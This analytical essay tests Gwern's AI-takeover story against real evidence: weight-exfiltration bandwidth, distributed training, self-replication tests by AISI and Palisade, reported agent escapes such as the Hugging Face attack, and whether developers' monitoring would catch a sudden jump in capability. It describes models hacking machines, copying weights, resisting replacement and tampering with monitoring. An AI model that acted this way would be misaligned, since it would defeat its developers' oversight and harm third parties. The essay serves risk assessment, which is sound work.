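| Model | Approximate size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
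|---|---|---|---|
| HQU (fictional) | 50 terabytes | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| Kimi K2 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 52 seconds |

Because the weights are large, one of a developer's simpler defences is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At 10 megabits a second, copying out a terabyte takes more than nine days, and copying out HQU would have taken 15 months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such controls. They protect small models much less well, since copying out gpt-oss-120b at the same speed would take under 15 hours.

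Clippy's first host has a few dozen terabytes of space, which Gwern calls just barely enough, and Clippy runs there "agonizingly slowly, as if running on a laptop". It might be even slower than that. An ordinary language model uses all its weights to produce each word or piece of a word. If the host reads them from disk at 10 gigabytes a second, each piece takes 83 minutes, and a short command of 20 pieces takes more than a day. If all the weights fit into fast memory and are read at 500 gigabytes a second, the same command takes about half an hour. The story's timetable for the first day therefore requires either a very unusual rented machine or a network that uses only a small part of its weights at each step.

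### Gwern's reply, and the rejoinder

Gwern gave four reasons to think the penalty would be far smaller than the reader claimed:

1. Most of Clippy's work consists of separate simulations that hardly need to communicate. Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained on their own computers, worked this way. If scattered machines were more than 10,000 times slower, such projects would not have completed even a few days' worth of training.
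2. Methods such as ZeRO and PatrickStar split a large model across many chips and still get nearly half of the chips' theoretical speed, almost regardless of the model's size.
3. Researchers had measured the cost of training ALBERT, a small language model, on volunteers' computers. It was about a factor of 5, and Gwern didn't see where another factor of 2,000 would come from. Clippy also steals its computers, so it can afford to waste them.
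4. Clippy needs to train its big model only once, anywhere, by any method that works. If scattered machines won't do, it can break into a supercomputer.

The reader then explained that the figure of 100,000 was a rule of thumb for the gain from moving a highly parallel calculation, such as Bitcoin mining, from graphics chips to chips designed only for it. Comparing delays gave the same number, since a message inside a supercomputer can arrive in less than 100 nanoseconds, while one between cloud providers takes tens of milliseconds. The reader thought it generous to count only one of these effects, but admitted that neural networks were outside their expertise and that none of this was central to whether a hard takeoff is possible.

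Gwern answered that the chips people use for neural networks are already the specialised ones. If better hardware were 10,000 times faster than an ordinary Nvidia card, a few hours on a rented machine would achieve more than years of training at home, and nobody would train anything on the card. The reader ended the conversation without responding to this.

Gwern was right about the chips. In the story, each of MoogleBook's chips equals at least eight ordinary devices, far fewer than 100,000.

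The comparison of delays is correct, but it doesn't establish a slowdown of the same size. Suppose a machine computes for a time *c* and then waits for a message, which takes *m* on the fast network and *M* on the slow one. The slowdown is

*(c + M) / (c + m)*.

Suppose *m* is 100 nanoseconds and *M* is 10 milliseconds, a ratio of 100,000. A program that computes for a microsecond between messages then becomes about 9,000 times slower, but one that computes for a second becomes only 1% slower. Much supercomputer work, such as weather simulation, requires frequent messages between neighbouring machines, which may explain the reader's intuition. Whether that intuition applies to Clippy depends on how often the machines have to communicate and how much data they have to send.

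Two of Gwern's examples are weaker than he made them sound. ZeRO and PatrickStar run inside a single cluster with fast connections, so they show little about running a model across the internet. The largest version of ALBERT has about 235 million parameters, while a 50-terabyte model with two bytes per parameter would have 25 trillion, around 100,000 times as many.

### Searching, running one copy, and training

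Independent searches suffer least from slow connections, because each machine only has to send back a short result. In Leela Zero, for example, volunteers' computers played games and sent in the records, while the network was trained centrally. Gwern was therefore sensible to have Clippy use its rented machines for search, although a machine can only search with a model that fits on it.

Running one large copy is much harder. A home computer with a good graphics card might have 16 gigabytes of memory on the card, so a 50-terabyte model would need 3,125 such computers, each holding a slice of the network. Every word would pass through all the slices in turn. At 20 milliseconds per transfer, one pass would take over a minute, even if the computing took no time. Rented servers with 640 gigabytes each would cut the chain to 79 machines and a pass to about 1.6 seconds. If HQU originally needed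 20 milliseconds, Clippy would think about 80 times more slowly on the servers and 3,000 times more slowly on the home computers. The reader's estimate of a 100,000-fold slowdown is too high for both, and Gwern's estimate of 5 or 10 is too low.

The chain can work on thousands of texts at once, like an assembly line, so its total output could still be large. But it would be poor at any task in which each step depends on the last, such as reacting to a defender who is shutting down machines. In 2022, the Petals project ran a real model with 176 billion parameters this way, over the internet on consumer graphics cards, at about one step per second. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but the model was less than a hundredth of HQU's size.

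Gwern avoids most of this problem by assuming that Clippy can make copies of itself that are 1% of its size and 1% less capable, which he says would fit on ordinary smartphones. One percent of 50 terabytes is 500 gigabytes, far more than a phone's memory. Such a copy would fit on 32 home computers, though, and a pass would take roughly 0.6 seconds. The assumed compression therefore matters more to the plot than connection speed.

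Slow connections hamper the training of a new large model most. In the standard method, all the machines compare their proposed changes to the weights after every step, and the full set of changes is as large as the model. For a 50-terabyte model, one full exchange over a 1-gigabit connection takes 4.6 days. Gwern knew this was a problem. In the story, Clippy still needs several hours on Monday to exchange one round of updates "despite intense engineering".

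On Tuesday Clippy starts training a new model anyway. The narrator admits that this would normally take even the largest botnet far too long, then has Clippy invent a better optimisation method that finishes decades of training in days. Clippy also captures a secret supercomputer with 500 terabytes of memory, enough for a few fast copies, as in Gwern's fourth reply. The supercomputer is a fair way to run a large copy, provided that such a machine exists and is badly guarded. The new optimisation method is harder to accept, because Gwern promised to use known methods.

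### The hundred-thousand-fold gain

Near the end of the week, Gwern's narrator states that Clippy has used about 100,000 times as much computation as HQU. The figure comes from counting devices. HQU ran for one day on 4,096 chips, each worth eight ordinary devices:

*4,096 × 8 × 1 day = 32,768 device-days*.

Clippy uses half of its billion devices for seven days:

*500,000,000 × 7 days = 3.5 billion device-days*.

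The ratio is about 107,000. The multiplication is right, but Clippy doesn't capture the billion devices until Sunday. If it has them for five days, the ratio falls to about 76,000.

A more serious problem is that the count treats every device as if it were always computing. If the devices compute for a time *c* and then spend a time *x* exchanging results, with no overlap, the useful gain is

*107,000 × c / (c + x)*.

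If the devices spend one hour computing for every four hours exchanging data, the gain is a factor of about 21,000. Gwern's factor of 5 for crowdsourced training gives the same number. With the reader's factor of 100,000, half a billion captured devices would do only about as much useful work as HQU's original cluster. The two sides therefore disagree about whether Clippy becomes vastly more powerful in its first week or gains almost nothing.

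Even 21,000 is a kind of upper limit, because more computation per exchange doesn't make up for having fewer exchanges. If an exchange takes four hours, Clippy has time for about 30 of them in five days. Each would combine far more examples than is usually useful. Gwern's narrator says Clippy's methods can take bigger steps, which is also invented. For independent searches, *x* is close to zero, so the original count is roughly fair for those.

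### Training over slow links since 2022

Researchers have since made training over the internet much more practical, mainly by letting each site train alone for many steps and compare results only occasionally. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. The servers worked alone for 100 steps between exchanges and compressed the changes they sent, which together reduced the traffic by a factor of about 400. They spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world.

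In 2025 the company used a similar network for reinforcement learning on INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors' machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group of machines updated the weights. Sending out each new version, about 62 gigabytes, took around 14 minutes. In 2026, participants connected over the ordinary internet trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, from scratch on about 1.1 trillion pieces of text.

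These results support Gwern on the main point. The penalty for working across continents was less than 20%, far below a factor of 100,000 and even below the factor of 5 he gave. But the projects had advantages that Clippy lacks. Each server in the INTELLECT-1 network had eight of Nvidia's best data-centre chips and could hold the whole model. Clippy has to use ordinary computers, which could each hold at most a tiny part of HQU and which their owners may switch off at any moment.

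The projects were also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is about a sixtieth of what xAI used for Grok-2 in 2024, and developers have trained larger models since. An escaped model could probably use methods like these to keep training a moderately sized copy of itself on rented servers. Nobody has come close to using them to train a model a thousand times larger than its predecessor, as Clippy does in three days.

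### Tests of self-replication

The sums above assume that a model can copy itself. It normally can't read its own weights, any more than a person can inspect their own neurons. But *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to a file system could copy the file containing its weights and start a new instance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills a model would need to copy itself out and run elsewhere. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results on 11 of the 20 tests in its RepliBench set. The tests cover obtaining weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy on them, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time on a cloud provider's machines. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but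 by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Models did best on the early stages, such as getting money and computers, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without being noticed. Even a 60% chance of success at each of the four stages would give only a 13% chance of completing them all.

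In *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) used a stricter definition that also requires a copy to persist and work in different computing environments. They found "significant obstacles", including the models' trouble retaining context.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent one machine and told it to break into another, copy a model there and get the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. They say they were the first to show a model doing all of this with its own weights.

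| Model | Weights it copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
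| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |

The most striking result is the rise from 6% to 81% within nine months between two models of the same family. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models and publishes their weights. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had a higher success rate than the one with 122 billion, though with about 50 runs each this could be chance. The smaller one runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model can therefore be far smaller than the 50 terabytes in Gwern's story and still attempt an escape.

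The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9% at the second stage and 6% at the third.

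The conditions were very favourable to the models. Each target had one easy weakness, no defences, and a chip powerful enough to run the copy, which most computers on the internet don't have. Nobody tried to stop the agent or remove the copy afterwards. Installing the copy was still the hard part, as in AISI's tests. The 122-billion-parameter model gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but left a working copy in only 19%.

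Anyone can download the weights of the models that copied themselves. In some runs the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending its own copy. A published model is already outside its developer's control, and the main risk is that a person deliberately sets it loose. Claude and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, which their developers guard, so they copied Qwen's. Air and colleagues therefore measured how well these two models can break into a poorly secured machine and install software on it. They did not test whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

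All these agents were following instructions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two experiments that come closer to spontaneous replication. In one from 2024, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In the other, from 2025, more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. The researchers set up both situations to see whether this would happen, so the results don't show how often it would in ordinary use.

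### Has a model done it outside a test?

News reports in 2026 often used the word "escape" for events other than a model copying itself out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) applied it to models that got out of internal tests and hacked outside companies. In the largest of these cases, the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that the agents had downloaded four private collections of code, but its summary doesn't mention any copied weights. Air and colleagues write that no weights were transferred in another incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos model got out of its isolated test environment.

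No publicly reported incident of 2026 appears to have involved a model copying its weights to computers outside its developer's control. The agents sent commands to other people's machines while the models kept running on their developers' hardware. This is limited comfort, because a successful secret copy wouldn't be reported. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, even though those agents were making little effort to hide from people.

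A model may also have no need to leave. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of that attack, expects that within about six months the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. These copies would already have the fast chips, short connections and weights they need, so none of the obstacles in this argument would apply. They could also tamper with the monitoring and draw newer models into the group. This is her personal forecast of what agents will be able to do, and she doesn't predict a takeover in that time. But if the company's own computers are the best place to run a large model, a well-informed Clippy would have had good reason to stay at MoogleBook.

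### What would change the assessment

The most informative test would be for a developer to put a dummy file the size of its real weights behind its usual protections, ask its best agent to get the file out, and have its security staff respond as they would to any intruder. If the agent repeatedly succeeded, the first day of Gwern's story would be much more believable. If it reached the file but couldn't send it out, that would suggest that limits on outgoing traffic work, at least for large models.

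Keeping a copy running is a separate matter. Palisade's researchers stopped their chain after less than three hours. AISI's main reservation would be removed by evidence that a copy could earn money, rent its own computers and survive for months while people tried to remove it. For the later part of the plot, somebody would have to train a model of leading size on ordinary home computers with ordinary connections, for no more than about 10 times what it costs in a data centre.

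Companies have less reason than before to check whether a model can replicate itself. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes a model's release depend on this ability, and Anthropic has removed it from the list that triggers its stricter safeguards.

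## Could its abilities rise before anyone noticed?

A developer that knows its model can break into computers can guard the weights more carefully, but MoogleBook doesn't know. Nobody is watching the logs on the night HQU acquires its concept of itself, and according to the narrator of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, watching would not have helped. The graphs show only overall reward and prediction error, where the change is a bump smaller than the usual noise. The company's researchers also believe this concept would require models at least a hundred times larger than any in existence. A preprint from the European division suggests otherwise, but the man running the job has not read it.

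In Kokotajlo's and Christiano's histories, the systems improve over years in plain view, and people keep using them because they are useful. Proof that abilities always rise smoothly would make neither history less plausible, but it would make Gwern's plot much less plausible, because the model in it goes from harmless to dangerous between two glances at a screen.

### Grokking, and a graph that averages everything

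Gwern took the word "grokking" from a paper that was two months old when he published. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of artificial arithmetic with some entries left out. A network soon gave the right answer for every entry it had trained on, but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Much later, in one case after roughly a thousand times as many training steps, it reached a perfect score on those too. This took longer with smaller tables.

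In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. As the weights get larger, the error on training examples falls and then stays low, but the error on new examples falls and then rises again, so it is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights quickly fits its training examples, then drifts towards the middle range as training shrinks the weights, so its error on new examples falls later. By adjusting such conditions, the researchers produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks. Grokking can therefore happen outside toy problems, but not every large network must go through it.

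Progress can be smoother when networks are trained by reward. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play the board game Hex and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He had wondered whether the results would show spikes, which might mean that a network had hit on some key insight, but he found none. On larger boards, the networks needed more computation before they played better than at random, about four times as much for each extra row and column, but the results on small boards predicted this well. He acknowledged that the smoothness might be unique to Hex and its simple rules.

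Gwern is right that a developer could miss a jump by looking at the wrong graph. A network that groks already has perfect scores on its training examples, so only a test on new examples can show the change. Averaging scores across tasks can also hide a jump. Suppose HQU has 10,000 tasks and its score on 20 of them goes from zero to 100%. The average rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody will notice if it normally varies by a whole point.

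On a separate graph for those 20 tasks, however, the rise is enormous. A program can check 10,000 graphs every few minutes and stop the run when one jumps, even while the researcher sleeps. MoogleBook misses the jump mainly because of how it keeps its logs. It would have more trouble detecting an ability that no task measures, such as HQU's concept of itself. Even with good logs, the company would have learned only that the model had improved at something.

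### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Gwern's researchers expected size to matter because it had mattered for language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 got almost all three-digit addition wrong until it had 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training. Techniques could be emergent too, as when asking a model to write out its reasoning did not help until the model had around 100 billion parameters.

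One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the reason. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, also did no better than guessing at 62 billion parameters, but it beat guessing at 540 billion.

These comparisons are between finished models of different sizes, whereas HQU changes within one run. The larger PaLM also took about ten times as much computation as the smaller, so an ability that grew steadily over that range would look like a jump on a graph with no points in between.

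In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that many of the jumps come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the point: all-or-nothing scores leap, while the probabilities underneath them change smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is

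*p¹⁰*.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A developer who recorded only the right-hand column would see nothing for a long time and then a sudden success, which they could have anticipated by recording the left-hand column.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer rose with model size even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets credit only when it gives the right option a higher probability than the others.

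The critique is convincing about measurement, but it is less reassuring about safety than it seems. A break-in either succeeds or fails, so the table applies equally to a break-in that takes ten steps. The victims experience a jump even though the skill rose smoothly. The critique does establish that the developer could have had a warning, provided it gave partial credit for the steps.

### Forecasting one skill at a time

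OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company accurately predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less. The same report describes a case where simple extrapolation failed. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging whether a bet was sensible when it happened to turn out badly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

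*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the methods that researchers have tried since. One of them has two stages:

1. Predict the model's error at predicting text from the amount of computation. This relationship has held over an enormous range.
2. Predict the score on a particular task from that error.

The second stage is the weak one, because if every model so far has scored at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Another method sorts tasks into groups and forecasts only the groups whose scores are predictable. That is sensible for planning a product but not much use if the dangerous skill is in one of the other groups. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also cites findings that further training often brings out abilities a model already had, so two models with similar amounts of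 computation can perform very differently.

The best-documented surprises for developers come from such hidden abilities. In the 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's researchers wrote that early work with GPT-3 had shown that it could write simple programs, though nobody had trained it specifically for that. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for a version of GPT-3. Its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to its weights, because earlier prompts had not drawn out the ability.

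These discoveries support Gwern's general worry more than his particular mechanism. A model can have an important ability for months without its makers knowing, even if the ability didn't appear overnight. The Hugging Face break-in also fits a gradual rise, since complicated cheating had become more common during a training run, but the attack still happened.

### What ten times more search buys

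Clippy's second rise in ability comes from search on rented computers. Gwern puts the gain at 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. The most likely source of this figure is a 1995 paper about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the Deep Blue team's estimate of the same gain for each tenfold increase in speed, but it is unclear whether Gwern took the figure from there.

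A hundredfold increase in computation turned an even chance of winning into 91%. When Clippy later has 10,000 times its original computation, it gains 800 Elo points and the chance rises to 99%. Gwern's narrator says at this stage that Elo points are no longer meaningful. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) uses the formula behind these percentages to rate MuZero.

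The calculation looks less impressive if the chance doesn't start at 50%. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so *k* times the computation gives

*new odds = old odds × 10^(200 log₁₀ k / 400) = old odds × √k*.

Using 10,000 times as much computation multiplies a plan's odds of success by 100. A plan with one chance in a hundred then succeeds about half the time, but a plan with one chance in a million still fails about 9,999 times out of 10,000.

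The gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in computation varies widely. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and 246 for Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that 512 simulated continuations per move made the Go program KataGo about 1,762 points stronger than it was without search, an average of 650 per tenfold increase. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that gained 1,593 points from search, but only 137 of them from the last tenfold increase.

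| Measurement | Points per tenfold increase | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue team's estimate, chess | 200 | 76% |
| Thompson and colleagues, chess | 242 | 80% |
| Thompson and colleagues, Go | 246 | 80% |
| *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Go, average | 650 | 98% |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, last increase | 137 | 69% |

Some of the spread comes from the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that strong chess players draw so often that their ratings bunch together. The comparison of historical programs also mixes the effects of faster machines and better programming. Gwern's 200 is a fair middle value for games, and he mentions that returns diminish.

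He also assumes that Clippy can spread by making much smaller copies of itself that lose little ability. A much smaller copy of the 2026 chess program's network was 241 points weaker than the original, even though the copy ran 100,000 searches per move and the original ran 10,000.

There are better reasons to doubt that the figure applies to taking over the world. A game has fixed rules, whereas Clippy has to rely on its own imperfect model of the world. Ratings are also based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones. KataGo had a superhuman rating but lost to an opponent that had learned to exploit one of its blind spots, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent. Clippy has never competed against a government, and it would not know its own blind spots.

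Weather forecasting may be a better guide to work in the physical world. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power reduces the error in a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The average error in 2017 was 3 degrees, so if the trend continued, Clippy's ten-thousandfold increase would cut it to about 1.7. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than going from even odds to near-certain victory.

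### Fifty thousand petaflop-days

In Gwern's story, an international agreement called the Taipei Entente is supposed to catch dangerous training runs before they begin. Any run of 50,000 petaflop-days (about 4.3 × 10^24 operations) or more requires a month's notice and the approval of an ethics board. The agreement was meant to prevent another FluttershAI, an earlier rogue system that had needed more than 75,000 petaflop-days. HQU stays below the limit, partly because the researcher doesn't count the computation that went into his labelled data and borrowed settings.

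The limit was high when Gwern wrote this. GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 petaflop-days to train, and PaLM, which Google announced a month later, took about 29,000. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations, or 230,000 petaflop-days, and that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, or 5.3 million petaflop-days. GPT-4 used nearly five times the fictional limit, and Grok-3 used more than a hundred times the limit. Neither took over anything, so the limit was too low as a guess about where danger begins, at least for models of this kind.

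Governments later adopted limits of the same type, and set them higher.

| Rule | Limit in operations | In petaflop-days | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei Entente (fictional) | 4.3 × 10^24 | 50,000 | A month's notice and approval before training |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 116,000 | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; risk testing, security measures and reports of serious incidents |
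| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 | 1.16 million | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | 10^26 | 1.16 million | A public report when a model is released, and reports of serious safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety plan |

None of the real rules requires a developer to get permission before training a model, and HQU would fall below all their thresholds. But the researcher's trick with the borrowed data would work less well, because the EU's total includes computation spent on generating training data and on later training, and California counts later training too. California also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used internally, like HQU.

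A limit on computation works only if ability follows computation closely. Wei and colleagues warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed and may fall with better data. For example, one team found that training on instructions helped only models of about 100 billion parameters, but another team soon got a similar result with much smaller ones. These findings give some support to the part of Gwern's story in which HQU reaches its breakthrough at a size that everyone thought too small.

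### A steady index and uneven skills

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of whether progress since 2022 has been smooth. Epoch AI combines many tests by estimating an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α* for each test, so that the expected score is

*1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*.

This lets it compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. Its figures show a rise of about 14 points a year from late 2024 to September 2026. The trend sped up once, without a sudden jump in scores. METR's time horizons have also grown fairly steadily, though faster in recent years.

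This favours the gradual stories, but the index, like MoogleBook's graphs, averages over many skills. An average can hide a jump in one skill like the one from 6% to 81% between two Claude models in Palisade's self-replication test. The index also compares finished models, usually months apart, so it can't show whether an ability developed steadily during training or in one night.

To find out, a developer would have to save many versions of a large model during a single training run and test each on separate skills, giving partial credit for individual steps. Gwern's account of the night would look much stronger if one version could carry out a whole break-in when the version from a few hours earlier had shown no improvement even on the individual steps. The gradual stories would look stronger if the steps had been improving for weeks and forecasts from smaller models had roughly predicted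 when the model would manage a whole break-in. Those forecasts would need to be recorded before the run, because it is easy to fit a smooth curve to the results afterwards.

The tests also have to keep up with the training. If a realistic hacking test takes six hours and the training run takes a day, as HQU's does, the developer can complete only four tests in sequence. It can test several versions of the model at once, but the model keeps learning while the tests run unless the developer pauses training and leaves 4,096 expensive chips idle.
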